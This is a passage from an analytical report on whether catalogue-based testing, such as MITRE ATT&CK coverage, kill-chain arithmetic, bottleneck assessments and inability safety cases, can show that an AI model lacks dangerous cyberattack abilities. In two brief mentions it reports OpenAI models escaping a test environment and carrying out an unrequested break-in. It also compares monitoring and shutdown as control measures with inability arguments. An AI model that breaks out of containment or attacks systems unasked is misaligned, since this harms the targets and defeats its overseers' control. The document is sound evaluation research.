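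The figure also depends on how the programmer arranges the code. Gay, Rajan and colleagues, in *The Effect of Program and Model Structure on the Effectiveness of MC/DC*, say that a programmer can "cheat" the measure by restructuring a program. The ticket program would behave the same if it checked age in one "if" statement and student status in another. Each decision would then have only one condition, so two tests, a 12-year-old student and a 40-year-old who is not a student, would give 100%. But if the first statement set the wrong price for children, the second would overwrite that price for the 12-year-old student, and both tests would pass.

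Researchers disagree about how well coverage predicts whether tests will find faults. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five large Java programs. They made 31,000 test suites by sampling at random from the developers' tests. They then planted small faults in the programs, such as a reversed condition, and counted how many each suite caught.

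Test suites with higher coverage usually caught more faults, but they also tended to contain more tests. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was weaker. Their measure is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. For Joda Time, a program that handles dates, it fell from at least 0.80 to almost zero. For Apache POI, which handles Microsoft documents, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted faults hardly any better than statement coverage did.

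Six years later, Holmes and co-authors criticised this method in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen, Gopinath and colleagues, 2020). They argue that comparing random suites of equal size can make a useful measure look useless. For one real fault, 91% of the random suites of a certain size found it. Because so few suites missed the fault, the method could not have shown a correlation above 0.56.

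Chen and colleagues instead built suites one test at a time, adding a test only if it increased coverage, and tried them on 231 real faults. On average, these suites found more faults than random suites with the same number of tests. So coverage is a good way to choose tests, but it is less good for deciding when to stop, because suites with full coverage often missed faults. When the researchers took suites that had found a fault and removed tests while keeping coverage at 100%, many of the smaller suites no longer found it.

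### Vehicles and unknown hazards

Makers of automated vehicles cannot list every situation on the road, so they begin by restricting each vehicle to an operational design domain. This is the set of conditions they designed it for, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. A shuttle bus might drive itself only in one district, in daylight and below 40 km/h. If the district has 12 junctions, and engineers distinguish three kinds of weather and four kinds of other road user, they have 144 combinations to test. If snow is outside the domain, the shuttle can stop when it starts to snow.

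A vehicle can still meet unexpected hazards inside the domain, and the international standard ISO 21448 (2022) deals with them. It covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, either because the vehicle's sensors or software are not good enough for the situation or because people misuse the vehicle in foreseeable ways. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them. Low sun that blinds a camera is a known hazard, so engineers can test for it and improve the design. A lorry carrying traffic lights might be an unknown hazard until a vehicle meets one and brakes on a motorway.

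Engineers have to show that the vehicle handles known hazards well enough. They also have to search for unknown hazards, for instance with long drives on public roads or varied simulations, and then argue that the remaining risk is acceptably small. Under the standard, a completed list of known scenarios is therefore not proof of safety, even for a vehicle with a restricted domain.

The argument about remaining risk relies on ordinary traffic. If a test fleet drives long enough on the roads customers will use, hazards it never encounters will probably be rare for customers too. The same reasoning does not apply to attackers, because someone who finds a rare situation in which a model helps with an intrusion can recreate it as often as they like. ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to other standards.

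### Four conditions

In software and vehicles, coverage supports conclusions about untested cases to the extent that four conditions hold:

- **A finite list.** Someone can write down all the items that matter.
- **Similar behaviour within each class.** A test of one member of a class is a good guide to the others.
- **A fixed system.** What people use is the same as what the engineers tested.
- **A bounded domain.** People use it only in the conditions that the list describes.

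The ticket program comes close to meeting all four conditions, but its mistake about 18-year-olds means it fails the second. The test with a 12-year-old was a good guide to 11-year-olds but not to 18-year-olds, whom the bus company puts in the same class. Each condition is harder to meet for a general-purpose AI model, because it accepts any text, uses tools and can combine its skills in ways nobody planned.

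An attack catalogue is finite, but it lists what people have seen attackers do rather than everything a model can do. The list for the ticket program comes from the program's code, and nothing outside that code will run. A list of all possible prompts would be complete but far too long to use. If a model distinguishes 100,000 tokens (words and word fragments), there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens.

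Testing can work even when there are too many inputs to try them all. Engineers can test the ticket program on a few ages from each class because they can read the code and see that it treats everyone under 18 alike. Nobody can read a large model's weights and see which attacks it treats alike, so testers have to assume that procedures which look similar to a person are similarly difficult for the model. Results from security products are a reason for caution about this assumption. Shen and colleagues report that the attack on Linux in MITRE's 2022 round followed a similar pattern to those on Windows. Only 9 of 17 products blocked it, compared with 21 of 22 in each of the first two Windows tests. Models might generalise better from one system to another than these products did, but testers would have to show that for the model in question.

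If a model fails every exercise because it cannot keep track of a long task, its failures on 50 techniques suggest that it will also fail on the next 50. If each failure has a different cause, they are weaker evidence about the next 50. Testers who read the logs to find out why the model failed can therefore generalise further than those who only count failures.

The third condition fails even when a developer never changes the model. Airlines fly the software that engineers tested, and engineers can retest it after any change. But a model's users keep changing how they prompt it and which tools they give it, and the developer cannot retest after changes that an attacker makes in private. A model's output can also vary when nothing has changed. If it succeeds at a procedure in an average of one in 100 independent attempts, ten attempts will all fail about 90% of the time.

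The shuttle's makers can keep it within its domain by having it stop when it snows. A developer can restrict what a model does for users, but those restrictions are safeguards, and a negative finding is about what the model could do without them. Limiting the claim to certain attackers and a set period does not keep other attackers away. Even a test environment may fail to contain a model, as OpenAI found in July 2026.

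Combining techniques makes the list even longer. An attacker could form 25,651 pairs from 227 techniques, and more than 570 billion sequences of five different techniques. Most of these would make no sense as attacks, so nobody needs to test them all. But no one has a list of those that make sense, and marking each technique as covered does not show which combinations the testers tried.

Some uses of AI meet the conditions much better. Suppose a company uses a model to sort customers' letters, and its software accepts only one of ten labels as an answer. The company can fix the version of the model and the instructions, list the kinds of letter it receives, and sample from each. It could then learn something useful from coverage about the letter-sorting system, but very little about what the same model could do with a terminal and a network connection.

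### Neuron coverage

Researchers once hoped to obtain a finite list of things to test from the model itself. Code coverage does not work for a neural network, because almost any input runs all of the code. What the network does depends on its neurons, small units that each calculate a number from the numbers they receive. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues proposed counting a neuron as covered if at least one test input pushed its output above a chosen level. Their system searched for inputs that raised this neuron coverage and made several similar networks disagree. It found thousands of errors, including cases where a driving model would have steered into a guard rail. *DeepGauge* (Ma and colleagues, 2018) divided each neuron's range of outputs into sections and counted how many the tests reached.

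Later studies soon cast doubt on the idea. In *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019), Li and colleagues found that, for natural inputs, a test set's coverage did not correlate strongly with the number of inputs the network got wrong. They suggested that the earlier successes came mostly from searching for inputs that fool a network, not from coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Harel-Canada and colleagues tested this more directly by adding neuron coverage as a goal to methods that search for errors. Higher coverage led the methods to find fewer errors and produce less natural-looking inputs.

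One reason is that a neuron takes part in many different behaviours, so seeing it active once reveals little about the rest. A set of tests can activate every neuron and still miss important failures. The experiments mostly used image classifiers that are small by today's standards, and they do not rule out a better measure based on a model's internal workings. But they show that a finite list is of little use if its items have no clear link to the failures testers are looking for.

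Later work had the more modest aim of deciding which inputs people should check first. Weiss and Tonella (2022) compared methods for this in a replication study that used thousands of trained networks. Simple measures of uncertainty in a network's output identified its mistakes better than neuron coverage did.

### What partial coverage is good for

Defenders of catalogue-based testing can reply that they use coverage to find what their tests leave out, not to prove anything about untested attacks. This use is sound, and of the four conditions it needs only a list. If a set of exercises includes nothing from ATT&CK's Exfiltration column, the testers have learned nothing about whether the model can get stolen data out of a network, and a coverage table makes this obvious. Inozemtseva and Holmes take a similar view of software testing, where they regard low coverage as a possible sign of inadequate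 tests but don't regard high coverage as a sign of good ones.

*A Survey of MulVAL Extensions and Their Attack Scenarios Coverage* (Tayouri, Baum and colleagues, 2022) used ATT&CK in this way. MulVAL is a program that works out which routes an attacker could take through a network, using rules about what each action makes possible. Researchers had published additional rules in 38 papers, but nobody had an overview of them. Tayouri and colleagues collected the rules and matched them to ATT&CK techniques to show which kinds of attack MulVAL still could not represent.

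A catalogue can also help testers who can run only a limited number of exercises. If they can run 50, choosing each from a different technique keeps them from running 50 versions of the same attack. Chen and colleagues' results give this some support, since tests chosen for coverage found more faults than the same number chosen at random. The support is indirect because their list of what to cover came from the program under test, whereas a catalogue does not come from the model.

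Finally, a shared list lets outsiders compare tests. If one laboratory reports exercises on moving between computers and another reports none, readers can see why their conclusions might differ. The comparison works only if the laboratories publish their procedures as well as the technique labels, because experts often label the same activity differently. The laboratories would also need to report the operating system, the tools, the number of attempts and the reason for each failure. A second laboratory could then try a procedure that the first one skipped.

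These benefits shrink when coverage becomes a target. A laboratory that has promised to cover 90% of techniques can get there fastest by trying one convenient procedure for each, and the model may never have been likely to manage that procedure. Forrester's *The MITRE ATT&CK Framework Is Not A Bingo Card* warns buyers of security products that even a product that detects every form of a technique might not detect an actual attacker. Testing a model on every form of a technique has a similar limit, since real attackers rarely stop at one technique.

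## Turning a catalogue into tests of an attack chain

An intruder usually has to complete several stages before doing serious harm. Stolen passwords are of little use to an intruder who can't reach the files they protect, and one who wants to sell those files still has to get them out of the network. Evaluators who want to draw conclusions about whole attacks have to decide which attacks to represent and which stages to test.

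### Google DeepMind's framework

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind made these decisions. The researchers began with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks that Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. Many were mundane requests for help with researching published software flaws, adding encryption to malware, writing more persuasive fraudulent emails and picking out sensitive documents from large collections. The researchers grouped examples by the seven stages of the kill chain and used ATT&CK to describe methods within each stage. They also drew on investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and on a public list of major attacks.

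From this material they chose seven typical attack chains:

- **phishing**, which tricks people into opening a malicious link or file;
- **malware**, such as ransomware;
- **denial of service**, which floods a system until it stops working;
- **man-in-the-middle attacks**, in which the attacker secretly reads or alters traffic between two computers;
- **SQL injection**;
- **zero-day attacks**, which exploit flaws unknown to those who could fix them;
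- **cross-site scripting**, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people open.

Rodriguez and colleagues next looked for bottlenecks, the stages that attackers find hardest or most expensive. Ten offensive security experts at Google studied 13 major attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, they estimated how many days and how much money a Google security expert of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's total cost.

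| Stage | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck (of 13) | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the target | 7 | 19% |
| Preparing a weapon | 9 | 36% |
| Delivering it | 4 | 8% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Installing malware | 2 | 3% |
| Setting up remote control | 3 | 6% |
| Acting on the final goal | 5 | 18% |

These figures are rough. Among the attacks in which the final stage was a bottleneck, that stage cost $525,000 on average with SolarWinds included and $16,500 without it. The figures also describe what is expensive for people, which may not be what is hard for a model.

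Rodriguez and colleagues then took 50 unpublished challenges from Pattern Labs, a testing company, so the model was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. In each, the model had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by breaking into a system or completing some other attack task. Some challenges involved a single flaw, some required the model to avoid detection, and others simulated a network in which it had to combine several skills. The model could issue up to 30 commands per challenge.

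The model was an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have long since surpassed. It solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both trivial ones, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection and hiding the attacker's identity, 30% on developing malware, 11% on gathering information and 6% on exploiting flaws. It often mistyped commands, fell back on generic strategies or kept trying small variations of approaches that had already failed.

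Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model lacked the skills to "enable breakthrough capabilities for threat actors". Low scores on bottleneck skills are reasonable evidence for this conclusion. But they did not calculate the chance that the model could complete any of the seven chains, and better software around the model might correct some of its failures, such as wrong command options.

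The choice of chains also limits what the finding covers. One of the three selection criteria was how often an attack had occurred, and the framework also weights individual techniques by how common they are. The other two criteria, potential damage and how much AI might help, partly compensate because they can favour rarer attacks. But the source material records only attacks that somebody noticed, and the 12,000 attempts include only what attackers thought to ask the models available at the time. Like ATT&CK itself, the selection is better suited to helping defenders, which is the framework's main aim, than to showing that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

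### OCCULT and the industry's guidance

*OCCULT* (Kouremetis, Dotter and colleagues, 2025) describes MITRE's own method of turning ATT&CK into tests, which includes three sets. According to Cyber Security News, one set has 30 multiple-choice questions about 44 ATT&CK techniques, and changes details such as usernames and network addresses so that models can't rely on memorised answers. DeepSeek-R1 answered every question correctly, while the older Mixtral 8x22B scored 60%. Another set uses synthetic records of a company network, and the third has models act as attackers in CyberLayer, MITRE's simulated network.

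A model can do very well on the multiple-choice test, which covers 44 techniques, without carrying out any of them. Low scores also need careful interpretation. On a longer version of the test, models averaged below 50% on questions about password spraying and Kerberoasting. Password spraying means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. Kerberoasting means requesting encrypted login tickets from a Windows network and cracking them offline. ATT&CK lists both under Credential Access, along with many other ways of obtaining passwords. A model that could use neither might still get passwords by copying them from a computer's memory.

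The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends using the kill chain and ATT&CK to work out how an attacker might use a model. Unlike DeepMind's selection, this process usually starts from the worst outcomes, such as the destruction of critical infrastructure, and works back to the stages where an attacker would need help. The guidance suggests testing whether a model does significantly better than other available resources at five tasks:

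- planning an attack;
- discovering a new zero-day exploit;
- developing complex malware;
- gaining higher privileges and moving through a network;
- attacking a well-defended target on its own.

The guidance says developers should base threshold decisions on several kinds of evidence, because a single evaluation is unlikely to be conclusive. It also says nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough. Part of the difficulty is that evaluators can't combine results for separate tasks into a result for a whole attack unless they know how the tasks fit together.

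### AND between stages, OR within them

To complete a chain, an attacker has to get through the first stage AND the second AND every stage after that. Within a stage, one technique OR another will do. If there are n stages, the chance of completing the whole attack is:

P(attack) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance of completing the first stage. Each later p is the chance of completing that stage *given that the attacker has completed the earlier ones*. If a stage has k techniques with chances of success q₁ to qₖ, the attacker can try them all, and their results are independent, then the chance of getting through the stage is:

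p = 1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂) × … × (1 − qₖ)

Suppose an AI model tries to steal files from a company. It has a 0.9 chance of getting into the network, a 0.8 chance of then gaining administrator rights, a 0.7 chance of reaching the server that holds the files, and a 0.05 chance of getting them out without being stopped. Its chance of completing the theft is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.0252, or about 2.5%.

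The last stage largely determines this result. If the model became perfect at the first three stages, its chance of success would only double, to 5%. Suppose the testers arrived at 0.05 for the last stage by trying every method in the catalogue, but an unlisted way of getting the files out works half the time. A model that used it would succeed with probability 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 25%. The estimate would be ten times too low because of one missing entry, even though every test result was correct.

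The low estimate for the attack depends mostly on the stage where the model did worst, so a missing catalogue entry can weaken the conclusion most at that stage. It would matter much less at the first stage, where the model already succeeds nine times in ten.

### A risk model built from ATT&CK tactics

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of arithmetic to nine scenarios, each specifying an attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to a leading state's spies stealing secrets. The paper estimates the yearly damage in each scenario by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per successful attempt.

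They started with the seven methods listed by Rodriguez and colleagues but expanded the list, because some of the methods, such as phishing, are only one step in an attack. They too favoured scenarios that had been common in the past.

To estimate the chance of success, they considered the 14 tactics then in ATT&CK and kept those whose failure would clearly stop the attack. They assumed every tactic they kept was necessary, so the chance of success is a product like the one above. Where they divided a tactic into techniques, they used one of three rules. AND means the attacker needs all the techniques. OR means any one is enough and the attacker can try them all. CHOICE means any one is enough but the attacker can try only one. In the example of the stolen files, CHOICE gives the 25% above if the attacker picks the better method. OR gives about 26% because the attacker can use both.

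Murray and colleagues represented each scenario as a Bayesian network, a diagram in which points represent uncertain quantities and arrows show which depend on which. The arrows start from an AI system's scores on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws. They lead to the chance of completing each tactic and to the other three quantities, and from there to the total damage. A computer repeatedly draws a value for each quantity from the range that experts consider plausible, which gives a range of possible damage.

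No data directly link a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of, say, moving between computers, so the researchers relied on judgement. Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers instructed the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, attackers using the best AI available in late 2025 caused more expected damage than attackers without useful AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. An AI system that could complete every benchmark task raised expected damage further. Of the 14 tactics, AI helped most with getting in (Initial Access), running malicious code (Execution) and causing the final damage (Impact), though this varied widely between scenarios.

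In the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, expected damage fell with the AI of late 2025. The fall may be due more to how the estimates were made than to the attacks themselves. Claude predicted that AI tools would hinder the attackers, and it often gave narrower ranges for attacks with AI than for attacks without it, which lowered the averages. For ransomware attacks on small companies, the researchers also had estimates from human experts, who expected much larger increases in damage than Claude did, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

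Murray and colleagues assume that every tactic is necessary, and this assumption matters more for negative findings than their numbers do. If it holds, an AI system with no chance of completing one tactic has no chance of completing the attack. But this follows from how they built the risk model, and they acknowledge that real attacks are messier. An attacker may use a tactic only to improve the odds, succeed at it partially, or need it several times. Each scenario also has only one path, and they say that entirely new kinds of AI-enabled attack would need a different approach.

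### Ruling out one stage

If a stage is necessary, evaluators may not need to test the others, because an attack can't be more likely to succeed than any stage it has to pass through. If a model has a 5% chance of getting the files out in a given attempt, its chance of stealing them in that attempt is at most 5%, however good it is at the other stages and however its skills are related.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes "bottleneck assessments", which rely on this reasoning. According to the report, developers can show that a model poses a sufficiently low risk even without safeguards if it lacks one or more bottleneck abilities. Its main example is biological weapons. If experts think novices can't make them because they lack laboratory skill, testers can check whether a model enables novices to carry out laboratory procedures. If novices with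 the model still perform well below expert level, testers can take this as evidence that the bottleneck remains. This interpretation assumes that the risk becomes unacceptable only when novices approach expert level.

A bottleneck assessment tests one necessary stage of an attack, so it needs far fewer tests than covering a whole catalogue. But it is hard to complete, because there are alternative ways through each stage and the tester has to rule out every one.

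The first stage of an attack is getting into a network. A model that can't do this by exploiting a flaw in a company's web server might instead send an employee a phishing email or use a password bought from criminals. ATT&CK lists all of these methods, so a careful tester would try them. A model that failed at each one might still get in by a method nobody has recorded. A bottleneck argument therefore reduces the problem from a whole attack to a single stage, but it still requires a claim about unlisted methods.

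A defender can sometimes block a stage of an attack without listing every method. Stolen files have to leave the network, for example, so a defender who controlled every way out could stop them. But this depends on how well that one network is defended, so it is little evidence of what the same model could do on other networks.

Even when a catalogue lists a method, testers can easily conclude too early that a model can't use it. For example, *From Capabilities to Performance* (Huang, Dave and colleagues, 2025) tested six AI agents, which are models equipped to carry out tasks step by step, on hacking exercises in seven categories that it matched to ATT&CK. All six scored 0% on man-in-the-middle attacks. Some attempts could not have worked because the test network's settings blocked the methods the agents used. The agents also couldn't watch traffic as it passed, so they missed brief opportunities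 to intercept it.

Huang and colleagues then added a monitoring module that alerted an agent when something changed on the network. They report that this resolved the failure and raised the share of all subtasks completed by the three modified agents by an average of 5 percentage points. A tester who had stopped at 0% would have wrongly concluded that the agents lacked an ability, when they lacked a tool. Even a permanent failure would not have blocked a stage of the attack, because intercepting traffic is only one way to obtain a password, and several of the same agents could obtain passwords by guessing them.

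The Frontier Model Forum's report warns of the same problem with tools. A model may fail a bottleneck assessment today and pass it later with software that nobody has released yet. Experts can also choose the wrong bottleneck. In the report's example, experts may regard coming up with ideas for new biological threats as a bottleneck, but a model that is bad at this might still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested.

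### Skipped stages

An attacker may not need the stage that a model fails at. Murray and colleagues point out that attackers don't use every tactic in every attack or always follow the order ATT&CK lists them in. In the earlier example, a model that can't get files out of the network can still encrypt them where they are and leave the company unable to work. If the encryption is easy, the attack's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%.

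The tests of the last stage would still support the claim that the model is unlikely to steal files, but not the broader claim that it is unlikely to do serious damage to a company. A bottleneck argument has to show that the stage is necessary for every harm the negative finding covers, which is easier if the finding names one specific harm.

### Skills that go together

Multiplying the results of separate tests can give the wrong answer, because the formula requires the chance of completing each stage *given success at the earlier ones*. Suppose half of all company networks are badly run, and a model has a 0.9 chance of getting through each of four stages on those networks but only a 0.1 chance per stage on the rest. Testers who try each stage separately on a random mixture of networks will find an average success rate of 0.5 per stage, and may conclude that the chance of completing an attack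 is 0.5⁴, or about 6%.

The real figure is about 33%, the average of 66% on a badly run network (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) and almost zero on a well-run one. The separate tests don't capture this because a model that has got through the first stage is probably on a badly run network, where the later stages are also easy. Skills can link the stages in the same way, since a model that reads error messages well will probably have an advantage at every stage.

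Testing each stage separately can also overstate what a model can do. Huang and colleagues found that agents made more and more mistakes as an exercise went on, because they lost track of what they had already done. A model that can manage each stage from a fresh start may therefore do worse when it has to complete them in sequence. In *CyScenarioBench*, the security company Irregular criticises existing benchmarks for testing isolated tasks, which misses the uncertainty of real operations and the way their steps depend on one another. It proposes tests based on whole scenarios instead.

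Testing a whole attack avoids the multiplication, and evaluators don't need to know in advance which stage is the bottleneck. They often run these tests on a cyber range, a simulated network in which the model has to find its own way to a goal. The Frontier Model Forum's 2026 guidance notes that ranges can be unrealistic because they lack defenders, but this may be an advantage for a negative finding, since a model that fails without defenders would probably also fail with them on the same network. However, a range represents only one network or a few, and the Forum's 2025 report warns that a model that fails in one simulation might succeed in a slightly different one.

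### Repeated attempts

A low chance of success per attempt is reassuring only if attackers can't make many attempts. If the model in the earlier example attacks 100 similar companies, with an independent 2.5% chance of success at each, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Murray and colleagues therefore count attempts per year separately from the chance that each one succeeds.

Attackers may also be able to repeat just the stage that fails. Suppose a model that reaches the files can try 20 times to get them out, with an independent 5% chance each time. Its chance of getting through the last stage rises from 5% to 64%, and its chance of completing the whole attack from 2.5% to about 32%. Real attempts would rarely be independent, since the first few might alert the defenders, or they might all fail for the same reason. But a tester who reports a 5% success rate should also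 say how many tries an attacker would get.

### Help from people and other models

Finally, the attacker or a helper can do the stage that the model can't manage. In DeepMind's survey, preparing a weapon accounted for 36% of the cost of an attack on average. If a model could do everything else, a skilled attacker could prepare the weapon and leave the model the stages that make up the other 64% of the cost. The model would then make the attacker much more productive, even though it still lacked a bottleneck skill.

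Less skilled attackers can buy what they lack. Criminals already split the work of an attack, and in one of Murray and colleagues' scenarios, people break into accounts and sell the passwords to others. An attacker could also combine two models. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of one model that is good at generating ideas but poor at working out the details, and another with the opposite strengths. Together they might pass a bottleneck assessment that each would fail on its own.

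A bottleneck argument is therefore strongest for an attacker who lacks the missing skill and can't get it from anyone else. Developers often have such attackers in mind, since most of their cyber thresholds concern help for people with little expertise. According to the Forum's 2026 guidance, developers generally don't discuss how highly skilled and well-funded groups might use a model. Those groups may need less help, but they are also the most likely to be able to complete a stage that the model can't.

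## The inability safety case and its treatment of novel attacks

A developer who concludes from failed tests that a model is safe to release assumes, among other things, that the tests resemble real attacks and that nobody has overlooked an easier route. A safety case is a document that states and argues for these assumptions as part of a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. According to Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the practice formally began in the UK's nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers adopt it, partly to explain how each model complies with the company's safety policy.

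*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out four kinds of argument that an AI system is safe. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm even without safeguards. A control argument relies on the safeguards, a trustworthiness argument on the system's good behaviour, and a deference argument on the judgement of other AI systems that people have reason to trust.

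In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) present the AI Security Institute's template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. They wrote it for a hypothetical model to show what a developer would have to establish. They call it a proof of concept and say that some of its claims could turn out to be false.

### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Goemans and colleagues build the case from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. A developer can divide the claim "the model poses no cyber risk" into a separate claim for each route to harm, but this works only if no route is missing. A developer can also replace "the model is bad at finding software flaws", which is hard to check, with "the model failed this set of flaw-finding puzzles". This works only if performance on the puzzles is a good indicator of the ability to find flaws in real software.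 Goemans and colleagues state these conditions as side-claims so that reviewers can challenge them.

A defeater is a stated reason why the case could fail. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, distinguish three types, which the flaw-finding puzzles can illustrate:

- A **rebutting** defeater contradicts the claim, as when somebody uses the model to find a flaw in real software.
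- An **undermining** defeater casts doubt on the evidence, as when the scoring program turns out to have marked correct answers wrong.
- An **undercutting** defeater accepts the evidence but denies that it supports the claim. The scores may be accurate, for example, but the puzzles may be much harder than anything a real attacker would need to solve.

### From the overall claim to a test score

The template's overall claim is that releasing the model does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues divide this into a claim about conventional attacks and a claim about novel ones. The table follows one line of argument about conventional attacks down to a test result.

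| Step | Example | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| Risk model | The model cannot raise a technical non-expert to a higher level of skill at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure | Governments may keep some attack methods secret |
| Proxy tasks | Two sets of puzzles, one on finding flaws and one on exploiting them | Evaluators may pick tasks the model does badly at; separate scores may miss what it can do by combining skills |
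| Evaluation result | The model scored no higher than a cybersecurity apprentice | Attackers may have better tools or training data than the testers |

The technical non-expert is someone like a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience. To set the pass mark, evaluators need to know how well people at each level do on the puzzles without the model. The developer also has to show that the testers brought out the model's best performance.

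The template defines uplift as raising an attacker to a higher level. A model that let an apprentice attack ten times as many companies, with no gain in skill, would therefore provide no uplift. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this and call for further work on the scale and frequency of attacks.

Tests can refute the claim this branch makes, and for the newest models they probably would. The US research organisation RAND gave people AI chatbots from August 2025 and eight hours to solve hacking puzzles. Both novices and technical users found the harder ones very difficult. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with no cyber expertise can now solve all of them with the help of AI agents. Puzzles have no defenders, so this doesn't show that a data analyst could break into a power station. But a developer of such a model could no longer cite failure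 on puzzles like these as evidence that the model couldn't help an analyst do so.

### Dividing attacks into conventional and novel

Goemans and colleagues define conventional attacks as those that use well-understood, currently observed techniques. Novel attacks use methods that are currently unknown and depend on AI abilities that were speculative in 2024. The template includes a side-claim that the two groups together cover every attack that matters. Goemans and colleagues regard this as logically true because the two groups are opposites, so they offer no evidence for it.

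Read strictly, their definitions of conventional and novel attacks do not cover every attack. If researchers have demonstrated a method in a laboratory but no attacker has used it, the method is neither "currently observed" nor "currently unknown". ATT&CK excludes such methods, so a developer who took the conventional attacks from that catalogue could leave these methods out of both branches. The simplest fix is to define a novel attack as any attack that is not conventional.

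The division is then exhaustive, but only by definition, because every attack is either on a list or not on it. It would be just as exhaustive if the developer knew of ten kinds of attack or ten thousand, so it doesn't show how many attacks are novel, how much harm they could do, or whether the model could carry them out. The developer still needs separate evidence that the novel branch is safe.

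Goemans and colleagues explain that developers may not be able to foresee novel attacks, and so can't write tests for them. Instead, they ask for three kinds of evidence:

- **Monitoring.** The developer watches how people use the model and what attackers are doing generally, with help from governments and groups that share information about threats.
- **Revision.** A written policy commits the developer to updating the safety case when monitoring reveals a new risk.
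- **Emergency response.** The developer has a procedure for quickly taking the model offline if the safety case is failing.

### Detection and response in place of inability

None of this is evidence that the model lacks an ability. Suppose a developer has two models, only one of which could invent a new kind of attack. The same staff monitor both, under the same policies and with the same shutdown procedure. All the evidence for the novel branch would be equally good for both models, so it cannot help anyone tell which one has the ability.

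The template's definitions lead to the same conclusion. An inability argument is supposed to hold even without safeguards, which Goemans and colleagues define as any technical or social mechanisms for preventing, mitigating or managing risks from the model. Monitoring and emergency shutdown both fit that definition. The conventional branch depends on the model being unable to do the harm, while the novel branch depends on the developer noticing the harm and responding, which makes it closer to a control argument.

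The claim for the novel branch of the safety case is that the model poses no risk of novel attacks. Monitoring and a response plan can't establish that. Monitoring finds a new attack only once somebody has begun using it, so there may already be victims, and a good response plan is at best evidence that the damage would be limited. A developer might still reasonably rely on both in deciding to release a model.

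Goemans and colleagues give two defeaters for this branch. Harm could happen faster than the developer can notice and respond, and developers have strong commercial reasons not to shut down a model. Volt Typhoon's long-hidden intrusions show that ordinary hacking is already hard to detect. Shutting down the model may not end the attack either, since an attacker who has learned a new method from it might be able to continue without it.

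The problem is worst for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't monitor how people use their copies or take those copies offline. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for such a model may need more foresight and more comprehensive risk modelling. Yet they introduced monitoring because developers may be unable to foresee novel attacks. The branch of the safety case that covers novel attacks therefore has very little support when the model is open-weight.

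In 2024, Goemans and colleagues pointed out that no language model had yet led to a novel cyberattack, and they called it "speculative" that future models would. That is harder to say since OpenAI's models carried out a break-in in July 2026, although an attack that nobody asked for doesn't necessarily use a new method.

### If a model fails the easiest attacks

Developers can't test every conventional attack either. Goemans and colleagues ask them to test at least the "easiest" risk models, those that require the least sophisticated abilities. The AI Security Institute explains that a model incapable of the easiest risky actions is very likely incapable of harder ones.

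Inferring that a model can't carry out a harder attack because it fails at an easier task is safest when the attack includes that task. A model that can't run commands on a computer it controls can't use that computer to move through a network, whatever else it knows. The inference is also reasonable when the model fails because of a general weakness, such as losing track of a task after a few steps.

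Otherwise, the premise holds only if tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models, which on average they are. The experimental Gemini model that Rodriguez and colleagues tested, for example, did worse on harder challenges. The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures difficulty by the time a human expert needs. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limited computing budget, would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's narrow set. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* applies the same approach to five sets of tasks, using curves that relate the chance of success to the time a person would need.

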